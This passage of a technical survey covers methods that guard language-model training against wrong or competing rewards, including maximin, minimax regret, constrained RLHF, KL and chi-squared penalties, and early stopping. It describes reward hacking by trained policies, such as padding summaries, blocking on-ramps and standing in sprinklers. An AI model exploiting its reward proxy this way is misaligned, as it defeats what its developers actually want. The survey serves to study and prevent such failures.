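*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) writes the maximin problem with a KL penalty as this kind of game, but wrongly claims that the solution always puts all the weight on a single reward model. A counterexample has β = 1 and two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and the other scores them 0 and 1. Training on either model alone raises the probability of its higher-scoring response to 73%, which leaves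 an average score of 0.27 under the other model. Equal weights leave the policy unchanged, with an average score of 0.5 under both.

### Multiplicative weights

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) gives an algorithm for solving such games. The system learns a task by watching an expert, without knowing the expert's reward. Syed and Schapire assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, with unknown, nonnegative weights. Each feature serves as a candidate reward. One version of the algorithm needs no expert.

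1. Give every candidate the same weight.
2. Train a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for the weighted sum.
3. Measure the policy's average score on each candidate, rescaled to a number gᵢ between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply each candidate's weight by b raised to the power gᵢ, where b is a little below 1, then rescale the weights so that they add up to one. Candidates on which the policy did badly lose the least, so their share of the weight rises.
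5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds. The final policy picks one of the T trained policies at random and follows it.

Syed and Schapire set b to 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), so the weights change more slowly when there are more rounds.

Suppose the responses are worth (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) on the two candidates, and b = 0.9. The maximin policy gives the first response a third of the time and averages 1/3 on each candidate. At equal weights, the first response has the higher weighted score, so the policy selects it. Each round, candidate 1's weight shrinks by a tenth relative to candidate 2's. After seven rounds it is less than half of candidate 2's, and the policy switches to the second response. From then on, the policy selects the first response once every three rounds. Over 100 rounds it selects the first response 38 times and averages 0.38 on candidate 1 and 0.31 on candidate 2.

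It matters that the weights change gradually, because if all the weight moved to whichever candidate had just done worst, the policy would alternate between the two responses and average 0.5 on one candidate and 0.25 on the other. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* warns that a player who responds only to the opponent's last move can loop indefinitely, and recommends multiplicative weights instead.

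Even with multiplicative weights, only the average over the rounds is a hedge, because each individual policy in the example scores 0 on one of the candidates. The weights also may not settle. *Multiplicative weights, equalizers, and P=PPAD* (2016) notes that in games like rock-paper-scissors the weights can move away from the solution, although Freund and Schapire proved that the algorithm converges to the value of the game.

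### What the guarantee assumes

After enough rounds, the final policy's expected result under the true reward is at most ε below the maximin value. For single responses scored between −1 and 1, Syed and Schapire's bound is about 40 ln k / ε² rounds for k candidates, if every step is carried out exactly. Ten candidates and ε = 0.1 would take about 9,300 rounds, and a hundred candidates would take only twice as many. The number of rounds needed by an earlier algorithm from Abbeel and Ng grew with k ln k.

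The guarantee holds for any reward that is a weighted mixture of the candidates, because no such mixture can fall below the lowest candidate. If the true reward differs from the closest mixture by up to d on any response, the guarantee weakens by 2d. A value that none of the candidates measures is therefore no better protected than under a plain average. Errors in training a round's policy and in measuring its scores also weaken the guarantee.

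The assumption that every round ends with a nearly optimal policy is demanding for a language model. Meeting it would take thousands of complete training runs, and the final policy would have to include all the resulting models. Syed and Schapire point out that at least one of the policies must meet the guarantee on its own. But which one depends on the true reward, so a developer who doesn't know the reward can't identify it.

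They tested the algorithm in a small driving simulation with one feature each for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and speed. One expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars, with 2.23 collisions a second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this behaviour, while the new algorithm learned to drive at medium speed without collisions, both with this expert and with no expert.

Syed and Schapire describe the policy learned without an expert as the best one for the worst-case reward, but which policy is best in that sense depends on how they scored the features. The collision and off-road features were each scored 0 or ½, and speed was scored ½, ¾ or 1. If the car avoided collisions and stayed on the road, speed could never score below the other two features, so even the slowest safe driving would have reached the maximin value. Subtracting ½ from every speed score would keep the speeds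 in the same order, but speed would then be the lowest-scoring feature when the car drove safely at medium speed. The maximin policy would have to drive fast some of the time and accept some collisions.

### Maximin for groups of people

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) applies maximin to language models when the candidates represent groups with different preferences. To find the groups, it starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments settle. During policy training, it measures the result for each group and takes the next PPO step on the reward of the worst-off group.

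This puts all the weight on one group at a time, which failed in the example above because the policy moved all the way to a new optimum each round. A PPO step moves the policy only slightly, so in a well-behaved problem it should hover near the point where the groups do equally well.

In a first experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the maximin version produced reviews that were both positive and short. The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. After four rounds, the method had correctly sorted all 60 simulated users into two groups. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred each trained model to the untrained one, for the first and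 second group in three sets of preferences.

| Training | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, groups equally large | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, first group ten times larger | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Compared with the last row, maximin gains 10 to 15 points for the minority and loses nothing for the majority. But maximin learned its reward models from equally large groups, so the middle row is a fairer comparison, and there it gains 8 points for one group and 1 to 3 for the others. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The direction is the same in all six comparisons, so the effect may well be real, but its size is very uncertain. A model that beats the untrained one for both groups may have improved mostly in ways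 that both groups like.

The evidence about the single reward model is clearer. When the two groups were the same size, it correctly predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, it predicted 72% and 42%, which is worse than chance for the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on a group's loss under a single reward, and this bound rises as the group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive.

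To find the worst-off group, the method compares scores from different reward models, so arbitrary offsets can distort the result, as they can with the per-response minimum. A developer can remove these offsets by subtracting each model's average score on the reference policy's responses. Maximin then raises the smallest improvement over the reference policy instead of the lowest score. Syed and Schapire similarly measure each feature against the expert's result. The scores must still be in comparable units.

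### When one candidate takes over

Maximin can also let a single candidate dominate. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) trains one model on several tasks and moves weight towards the tasks where the model earns the least reward. Under the strict worst-task objective, one task can dominate training. The same happens with candidate rewards if every response scores 0 on one candidate and above 0 on the rest. Maximin then puts all the weight on that candidate, so every response earns 0 and training can't improve the model. *MPO* (2025) says that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive.

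The opponent also ignores credences, as the per-response minimum does. One remedy is to charge the opponent for departing from the developer's credences, as in the derivation of the entropic rule, but with a single choice of weights for the whole policy. If the charge is α times the KL divergence, the opponent's best weights are proportional to

wᵢ · exp(−E(rᵢ)/α)

where wᵢ is the credence in candidate i. Suppose the responses are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the credences are 0.9 and 0.1. Plain maximin divides the responses evenly. With α = 0.2, the policy gives the first response 72% of the time, and once α passes about 0.46 it gives the first response every time. The developer still has to choose α, but at least the unlikely candidate no longer counts as much as the likely one.

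Some methods change the weights during training to speed up learning rather than to hedge. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) increases the weight of objectives that have more influence on the policy's updates. *SAW* (2026) gives more weight to rewards that vary more, relative to their average, within a batch of responses. These methods may neglect the candidate that maximin would protect.

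### Minimax regret

Maximin can sacrifice a lot of reward on one candidate for a small gain on another. Suppose the policy chooses between two responses. The first scores 1 on candidate 1 and 0 on candidate 2, and the second scores 0 on candidate 1 and 0.1 on candidate 2. A policy that gives the first response with probability p averages p on candidate 1 and 0.1(1 − p) on candidate 2. Maximin makes these averages equal, which gives p = 1/11. Compared with always giving the first response, this lowers the average on candidate 1 from 1 to 1/11 and raises the average on candidate 2 from 0 to 1/11.

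Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret on any candidate is smallest. A policy's regret on a candidate is the highest average reward any policy could reach on it, minus the average reward this policy reaches. Here the regrets are 1 − p and 0.1p, and the larger of the two is smallest at p = 10/11.

| Rule | Share of first response | Result on candidate 1 | Result on candidate 2 | Largest regret |
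|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 9% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Minimax regret | 91% | 0.91 | 0.009 | 0.09 |

If a point means the same on both candidates, maximin seems a poor trade, because it gives up 0.91 on candidate 1 to gain 0.09 on candidate 2. If the units are arbitrary, the table gives no reason to prefer either rule. Range normalisation would turn the responses into (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both rules would then choose an even mix. The two rules always agree when the best attainable result is the same on every candidate.

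Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, develop minimax regret for systems that make a series of decisions under an uncertain reward. They describe maximin policies as conservative because the worst possible reward determines them even when no policy could do well under it. Minimax regret instead guarantees that if the policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ in expectation, whichever allowed reward is the true one.

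Minimax regret is harder to compute than maximin. Regan and Boutilier allow any reward between a lower and an upper limit for each action in each situation. With maximin, a program can work backwards one decision at a time, but doing this with regret would let the opponent choose a different reward at every step. Regan and Boutilier therefore alternate between two problems. The first is to find the best policy against a short list of rewards. The second is to find the reward under which that policy has the most regret, which is then added to the list. This usually takes few rounds, but each round can be slow because the second problem needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every situation.

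They ask the user whether the reward for one action in one situation is at least some number, and use the current solution to choose questions whose answers could reduce the regret. Finding a good policy often requires only a rough idea of the reward, so they can skip many questions.

Minimax regret is simpler to compute with a short list of candidate reward models. The developer trains one policy on each candidate, subtracts the best average it reaches from that candidate's scores, and runs a maximin method on the results. This requires k extra training runs. A worse problem is that a reward model has more influence the easier it is to exploit. In the earlier invented example, a reward model gives 5 to padded summaries whose true quality is −2. If candidate 2 makes this mistake and candidate 1 scores the padded summary correctly, a good summary is worth (1, 1) and a padded one (−2, 5). Maximin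 always gives the good summary. Minimax regret pads 57% of its summaries, because it counts the mistaken 5 as the best achievable score under candidate 2. A KL penalty, or some other limit on the policies used to compute the best results, would reduce the effect.

### Thresholds

Developers can also pick one candidate to maximise and set a threshold θᵢ for the policy's average score on each of the others. Suppose a developer mostly trusts candidate 1 but wants an average of at least 0.3 on candidate 2. If the only two possible responses score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the two candidates, the best policy gives the first response 70% of the time and averages 0.7 on candidate 1 and 0.3 on candidate 2.

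Lagrange multipliers turn this into another game over weights:

maximise over π the minimum over μ of E(r₀) + μ₁(E(r₁) − θ₁) + … + μₖ(E(rₖ) − θₖ)

where r₀ is the main objective and no multiplier μᵢ may be negative. During training, a multiplier rises while its candidate is below the threshold and falls while it is above. Unlike the weights in maximin, the multipliers don't have to add up to one. A candidate that has comfortably reached its threshold can lose all its weight, even if it is still the lowest-scoring one.

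In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use thresholds to stop overoptimisation. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a person's actual reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used the average of several other measures of wording and variety as a stand-in for true quality. Training on either reward alone first raised this quality score and then lowered it. They call the turning point the proxy point and use it as the threshold.

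The two best of several objectives, each tested over five runs, kept the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while requiring the rewards to reach their thresholds. One treated the thresholds as minimums. The other held both rewards at the thresholds, using negative multipliers to push them down if they went over. Both ended with better quality scores than ordinary PPO with fixed weights, and the second did slightly better. It was also more stable than PPO when training ran three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results, so they need to be set fairly precisely.

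The main objection to this method is that finding the turning point requires some access to true quality, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. A developer with noisy reward models can pause training and ask people to judge the responses, but a developer with rival specifications has no agreed measure of quality and has to set the thresholds by judgement. This may still be easier than choosing weights, because a developer can often say what an acceptable result on one candidate looks like without saying how many points on it are worth one point on another.

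The multipliers can be unstable and may stay high after the policy has reached a threshold, so Moskovitz and colleagues put a smooth limit on their size and update them with little momentum. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tried the method with a language model as the reward, found that the smooth limit made the multipliers react too slowly, and replaced it with a cut-off at −1 and 1.

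The theory again guarantees convergence only for averages over training, not for the final policy. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that averaging the parameters of a large model in this way is infeasible, and replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the policy violates the constraint. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multipliers and, as its title indicates, aims to make the final policy converge.

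A limit on average harm also permits rare but severe harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF as training the policy to maximise helpfulness while keeping its expected cost, a learned measure of harm, within a limit. If the limit is 0.1, a policy can satisfy it with a cost of 10 on one response in 100 and zero on the rest. A later method, RAD, constrains the distribution of costs instead of only their mean.

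### Votes

All these methods require comparing the candidates' scores, even if only by choosing a threshold for each. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) considers candidates that are ethical theories, which may have no common scale. Utilitarianism counts all harm equally. Deontological theories judge actions by rules, and many treat causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. The paper proposes that a theory's influence should be proportional to its credence and shouldn't depend on the scale of its scores.

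Their first method, Nash voting, gives each theory a fixed budget of votes for a whole episode. A learned agent for each theory casts votes for or against every action, and the system weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. Each vote uses up part of the budget, so the agents learn to save votes for the decisions that matter most under their theories.

Ecoffet and Lehman test this on grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the system diverts it towards one person. When an episode contains only one dilemma, the agents have no reason to save votes, so both use all their votes and the theory with the higher credence wins, whether X is 2 or 200. When each episode contains two dilemmas and the agents don't know how serious the second will be, the stakes begin to affect the outcome.

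Nash voting also rarely produces a compromise. In another version of the trolley problem, the system can divert the trolley towards two people or push a large man in front of the trolley.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is a reasonable middle course when the credences are close, but neither theory ranks it first. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose it. Ecoffet and Lehman had trouble getting the votes to settle. They also worry that an agent might steer towards situations that force the others to use up their budgets, though they didn't test this.

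Their second method, variance voting, prevents tactical voting. Each theory's votes are its estimates of how good each action's consequences will be, divided by a measure of how much those estimates vary across actions, averaged over the situations the system meets. The system then adds up the votes, weighted by credence. This method responds to the stakes and chooses the middle option when credences are similar. But adding an option that neither theory ever favours can change the result. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the original dilemma, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology, many decisions changed from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

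A simplified calculation, with equal credence in each theory and X varying evenly from 1 to 10, shows why. Without the doomsday action, the system diverts the trolley when X is 7 or more. Adding that action makes the utilitarian scores spread out much more, so normalising shrinks the difference between one death and ten to almost nothing. The deontological scores spread out less. The system would now divert the trolley only if X exceeded about 32. Removing the doomsday action beforehand would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman don't see how to generalise that to less obvious ones. Nash voting doesn't have this weakness.

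No deterministic voting method avoids every such problem. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that if a method never picks an action that all theories rank below another, and ignores irrelevant options, then one theory must decide everything. Irrelevant options can change the result of variance voting, and Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting can pick an action that all theories rank below another.

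Developers can change the credences later without retraining if they trained the system on a wide range of credences. However, the experiments all use small grids. The case for voting also depends on the theories having no common scale, and Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge that one may exist but be difficult to find. If so, developers could ask people what the system should do in particular dilemmas, infer the scale from their answers, and go back to a weighted average.

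## Regularisers that protect against a wrong reward

The methods described so far all need a list of candidate rewards, and they protect a value only if at least one candidate measures it. A developer can also limit how far training moves the policy from a reference policy. If the reference policy behaves tolerably, a policy that stays close to it should too, even when judged by a reward that nobody thought to list.

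A policy's KL divergence from the reference policy limits how much it can lose on any reward that runs from 0 to 1, including rewards unrelated to the one used in training. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy at divergence K has an average reward at most √(K/2) below the reference policy's, so at K = 0.02 the loss is at most 0.1. But best-of-16 selection has a divergence of about 1.8, where the limit is 0.96, barely below the largest possible loss of 1. The same limit applies to gains, so at K = 0.02 the policy can't gain more than 0.1 on the right reward either.

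### The KL penalty as an adversary

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe more exactly which wrong rewards a KL penalty covers. The entropic rule came from an adversary who changes the developer's beliefs about a reward. Here there is only one reward, and the penalty on the policy plays the adversary's part. After the developer picks a policy, the adversary lowers the score of each response y by Δ(y), which may be negative, subject to

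sum over y of π₀(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

The policy's average altered reward is then at least E(r) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), the objective that training already maximises.

To see why, write C for the sum in the constraint and let q(y) = π₀(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β) / C. The average reduction under the policy equals

β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − β · KL(π ‖ q) + β log C

The second term can only lower this total, and log C is at most zero, so the reduction is at most β · KL(π ‖ π₀). The adversary reaches this limit by choosing Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). This choice lowers the score of every response that training made more likely and raises the score of every response that training made less likely.

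Suppose β = 1 and two responses, equally likely at the start, score 1 and 0. The optimal policy gives the first response 73% of the time. The adversary lowers the first response's score by 0.38 and raises the other's by 0.62, so both score 0.62 and changing the policy would not raise its average score. If the original scores were right, the policy averages 0.73, while always giving the first response would average 1.

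The constraint allows reductions of up to β log(1/π₀(y)), which is much larger for rare responses. At β = 0.1, the limit is 0.07 points for a response the reference policy gives half the time and 1.4 points for one it gives once in a million times. A KL penalty therefore mainly guards against a reward model that overrates unusual responses by a moderate amount. Raising β protects against larger errors but also keeps the policy from moving towards good unusual responses.

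The padded summaries in the earlier example have a larger error, scoring 5 when their true quality is −2. At β = 1, the penalised policy pads 47% of its summaries, and its true quality averages −0.62, compared with 0.48 for the reference policy. No other value of β beats the reference policy either. Best-of-4 selection reached 0.69 in the same example because it uses only the order of the scores. It picks a padded summary whenever one is among the four, but it would do so just as often if padded summaries scored 1.1 instead of 5.

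### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. If the reference policy's scores have such a distribution, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

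The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of responses scoring above it to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score. The divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/P), where P is the reference policy's probability of scoring above t. For c = 10, the divergence is roughly 30 log(t)/t when P = 1/t³, which approaches zero as t grows, but it stays near 10 when P = e⁻ᵗ.

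| Threshold t | Share of responses above t after the change | KL divergence, P = 1/t³ | KL divergence, P = e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain 10 points while behaving like the reference policy 99.999% of the time. If the extreme scores are errors, true quality stays the same. The proof shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed β would more likely move the policy far from the reference policy.

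They are more worried about developers who adjust β during training to keep the divergence at a target. Once the average score is high, the best way to raise it further may be to make rare exploits more extreme and offset the extra divergence by giving up quality in the other responses.

Light-tailed errors are harmless if they are also independent of true quality. Suppose a response's score is v + x, where v is its true quality and x is the error. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy reweights each response by exp(v/β) · exp(x/β). If v and x are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of v, so the policy's true quality is the same as if training had used v alone, and the errors only increase its KL divergence from the reference model.

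Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies by examining the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model were roughly normally distributed, which means light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring one they found was only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would mean a divergence of 13.35 from the chat model, while raising the average score by about 0.02. Best-of-n selection would need n above a million to reach the same divergence. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out heavy tails at higher scores.

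Overoptimisation happens anyway, and Kwa and colleagues attribute it to errors that depend on quality. In one of their examples, true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score has errors with a standard deviation of 2 for middling responses, those with true quality between −1 and 1, and is exact for the rest. Very high scores then almost always come from middling responses with large errors. However high the developer sets the threshold, the selected responses average no more than about 1 in true quality. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the selected responses cluster near the top of the middling range.) With independent errors of the same size, the average would rise without limit.

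Putting an upper limit on the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure. Wang and colleagues combined rewards using the logarithm of a probability, which has such a limit. But differences beyond the limit then have no effect on the policy. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, for which huge gains and losses are real and matter most.

### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

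Another approach is to state how good the training reward is and derive the penalty from that. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. The two rewards may differ by any amount on behaviour the reference policy never shows. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

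In their traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when the autonomous cars drive like people. But cars trained to maximise average speed learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic flowing freely but leaves everyone on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

A correlation can depend heavily on rare responses. The reward model in the padded-summary example is right about 99 summaries in 100, yet its correlation with true quality is −0.14, which is why no KL penalty could make it useful. If only one summary in 1,000 were padded, the correlation would be 0.75.

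The consequences are easiest to see as geometry. Rescale the proxy and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the reference policy's responses, and call them u and v. Let d(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 be the relative change in a response's probability. We can treat u, v and d as arrows, with the average product of two of them on the reference policy's responses as their dot product. Then:

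- the correlation r is the cosine of the angle θ between u and v;
- the policy's gain on the proxy is the dot product of d and u, and its gain on the true reward is the dot product of d and v, both in standard deviations;
- the squared length of d is the chi-squared divergence, written χ², which is another measure of how far the policy has moved.

If d makes an angle φ with the proxy, it makes an angle of at most θ + φ with the true reward. The true reward therefore rises by at least √χ² · cos(θ + φ), which is positive as long as θ + φ is less than 90°.

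The bound that Laidlaw and colleagues prove has a different form. The gain in true reward is at least

(1/r) · (gain on the proxy − √(1 − r²) · √χ²)

This bound is looser, but it is positive for exactly the same policies. It leads to a penalty of λ√χ² on the proxy reward, where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so the penalty is zero for a perfect proxy.

Chi-squared divergence penalises making rare responses common much more heavily than KL divergence does. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 1% adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence and about 100 to χ². In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that moved 0.1% of its responses to rewards above 10,000 had a KL divergence of 0.020 and a χ² of about a million. The gain on any reward is at most √χ² times that reward's standard deviation, so heavy tails can't produce a large gain at a small χ² unless the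 variance is infinite.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on traffic and four other tasks. In one, a policy sets lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions. In another, a policy gives insulin to simulated patients, and the proxy gives too much weight to the price of insulin. In a third, a robot waters tomatoes but earns extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The last is RLHF, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. In tasks with many steps, they applied the penalty to the policy's choice of action in a given situation, and also tried applying it to how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The table shows median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

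| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

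Much of the improvement comes from penalising the situations that the policy reaches, rather than its action at each step. Slightly smaller insulin doses barely change each action but add up to dangerous glucose levels. A KL penalty on the situations reached scored −48.9 in the insulin task, nearly as good as the chi-squared penalty. In RLHF, the two ways of applying a penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives only one response, because no later situations follow. The difference there between 16.81 and 16.94 is small compared with the variation between runs.

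The remaining loss depends on what the proxy leaves out. With the chi-squared penalty, the policy achieves 84% of the possible improvement over the reference policy in the traffic task and 86% in the insulin task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. A penalty can stop the policy from getting worse on political cost, but the training reward provides no signal for improving it. The experimenters also used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength, which a real developer couldn't do.

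### Stopping early

Stopping training early can also limit how far the policy moves. Moskovitz and colleagues found the turning point by measuring true quality. Karwowski and colleagues (2023) make a geometric argument for early stopping in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. The arrows above give a version of that argument that needs only an estimate of the correlation.

Suppose three responses are equally likely at first and the proxy scores them 1, 0 and −1. Training starts by moving straight along the proxy, shifting probability from the third response to the first. The angle φ between this step and the proxy is zero, so any true reward that correlates positively with the proxy improves. When the third response reaches probability zero, the first two have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and the policy can't go further in that direction. Training can then raise the proxy score only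 by shifting probability from the second response to the first, which is a step at 60° to the proxy. This step is sure to raise the true reward only if θ, the angle between the proxy and the true reward, is below 30°, which means a correlation above 0.87.

A developer who assumes a correlation of 0.8 should therefore stop at 2/3 and 1/3. One possible true reward at that correlation, after rescaling, gives the three responses 0.56, 0.85 and −1.40, so the second response is the best. At a correlation of 0.9, the first response is always the best, so training can safely continue.

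If the proxy was right, stopping here gives up a third of the attainable gain. The method protects against any true reward whose angle to the proxy is within the assumed limit, even if nobody has listed that reward. Like the chi-squared penalty, it relies on a correlation the developer has to estimate.

### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat every reward whose correlation with the proxy is exactly r as a candidate and apply maximin to this infinite set. Adding more strongly correlated rewards would not change the worst case for any policy that has increased its proxy reward.

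The worst case has a formula. Write a for the policy's gain on the proxy. Any true reward in the set is r times u plus √(1 − r²) times some other arrow at right angles to u. The adversary can't change the first part, so it points the second directly against the policy's remaining movement:

worst reward = r · u − √(1 − r²) · (d − a · u) / √(χ² − a²)

This lowers the value of responses that the policy favours by more than their proxy scores would justify in proportion. In the three-response example, if r is 0.8 and the policy always gives the first response, the formula gives exactly the scores 0.56, 0.85 and −1.40. Putting the worst reward back into the policy's average gives the objective

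r · a − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − a²)

which equals √χ² · cos(θ + φ). A developer can train on this directly, without simulating an adversary.

The maximin objective resembles the objective with the chi-squared penalty, except that it does not penalise movement straight along the proxy. At an assumed correlation of r = 0.8, the maximin policy in the example gives the first response a probability of 67%, compared with 93% under the chi-squared penalty. The weight on the penalty, relative to the proxy gain in standard deviations, is √(1 − r²) for chi-squared and √(1 − r²)/r for maximin.

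| Assumed correlation r | Weight, chi-squared penalty | Weight, maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 3.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 9.95 |

A low r therefore makes the maximin method far more cautious, while the chi-squared penalty barely changes below 0.5.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the same five tasks. For their method, they chose the r with the best worst-case result. This choice doesn't require knowing the true reward. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, so the reference policy would score 0.

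| Task (chosen r) | True reward, reference policy | True reward, chi-squared | True reward, maximin | Worst case, chi-squared | Worst case, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (0.3) | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic (0.7) | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin, thousands (0.9) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes (0.4) | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
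| RLHF (0.4) | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Maximin has a better worst case than the other method in all five rows, but a lower true reward in three. In RLHF, an ensemble of reward models reached 16.12, lower than both methods. Every worst-case value is negative, so the guarantee that depends on a positive value never applies. Keeping the reference policy would score 0, so training evidently doesn't find the policy that maximises the objective.

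One likely cause is the estimate of d. In tasks with many steps, the ratio of how often the two policies reach a situation can't be computed directly, so both methods estimate it with a classifier trained to tell the policies' behaviour apart. Training this classifier for longer, with no other change, improved the chi-squared method's worst case in the insulin task from −27.5 to −8.8. The problem should be milder for a chatbot, because a language model gives the probability of each response directly.

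The results also depend on r in ways that the theory doesn't predict. In traffic, the maximin policy earns more true reward than the reference policy at r = 0.3 and 0.4, and less at the other seven values tested. In the tomato task, r = 0.1 gives a true reward of 0.13, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. If the real correlation is at least 0.1, an exact solution couldn't do worse than the reference policy, so this too looks like a failure of training. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from a moderate r.

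They also suggest estimating r from a sample of behaviour for which the developer has true rewards. With 100 such examples and a measured correlation of 0.6, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71, and a cautious developer would use the lower end. The interval is trustworthy only if the sample includes the errors that matter. In the padded-summary example, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no padded summary, and the correlation would then appear perfect. This method can't be used with rival specifications, because nobody can supply the true rewards.

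A further version narrows the set of candidates by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary can choose only the weights, which cannot be negative. The trained policies then do beat the reference policy in the worst case, by 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. True reward in the pandemic rises to −9.9, the best of any method in this comparison. The adversary's weights also show which features the policy is most likely to neglect. The guarantee no longer holds if the list of features is incomplete. When Liu and colleagues let the adversary use features that appear in the true reward but not in the proxy, the two worst-case results fell to −0.12 and −0.17. Armstrong described the same problem for mixtures of candidates.

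### Staying where the reward model has data

Distance from the reference policy is an indirect measure of whether a reward model is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* instead penalises responses that are unlike the reward model's training data. It trains one network with two outputs, where one predicts the reward and the other predicts the next token of the responses in the comparison data. A response is supported only if the second output gives every token in it a probability above zero. Such networks give every token some probability, so in practice the test needs a small cut-off.

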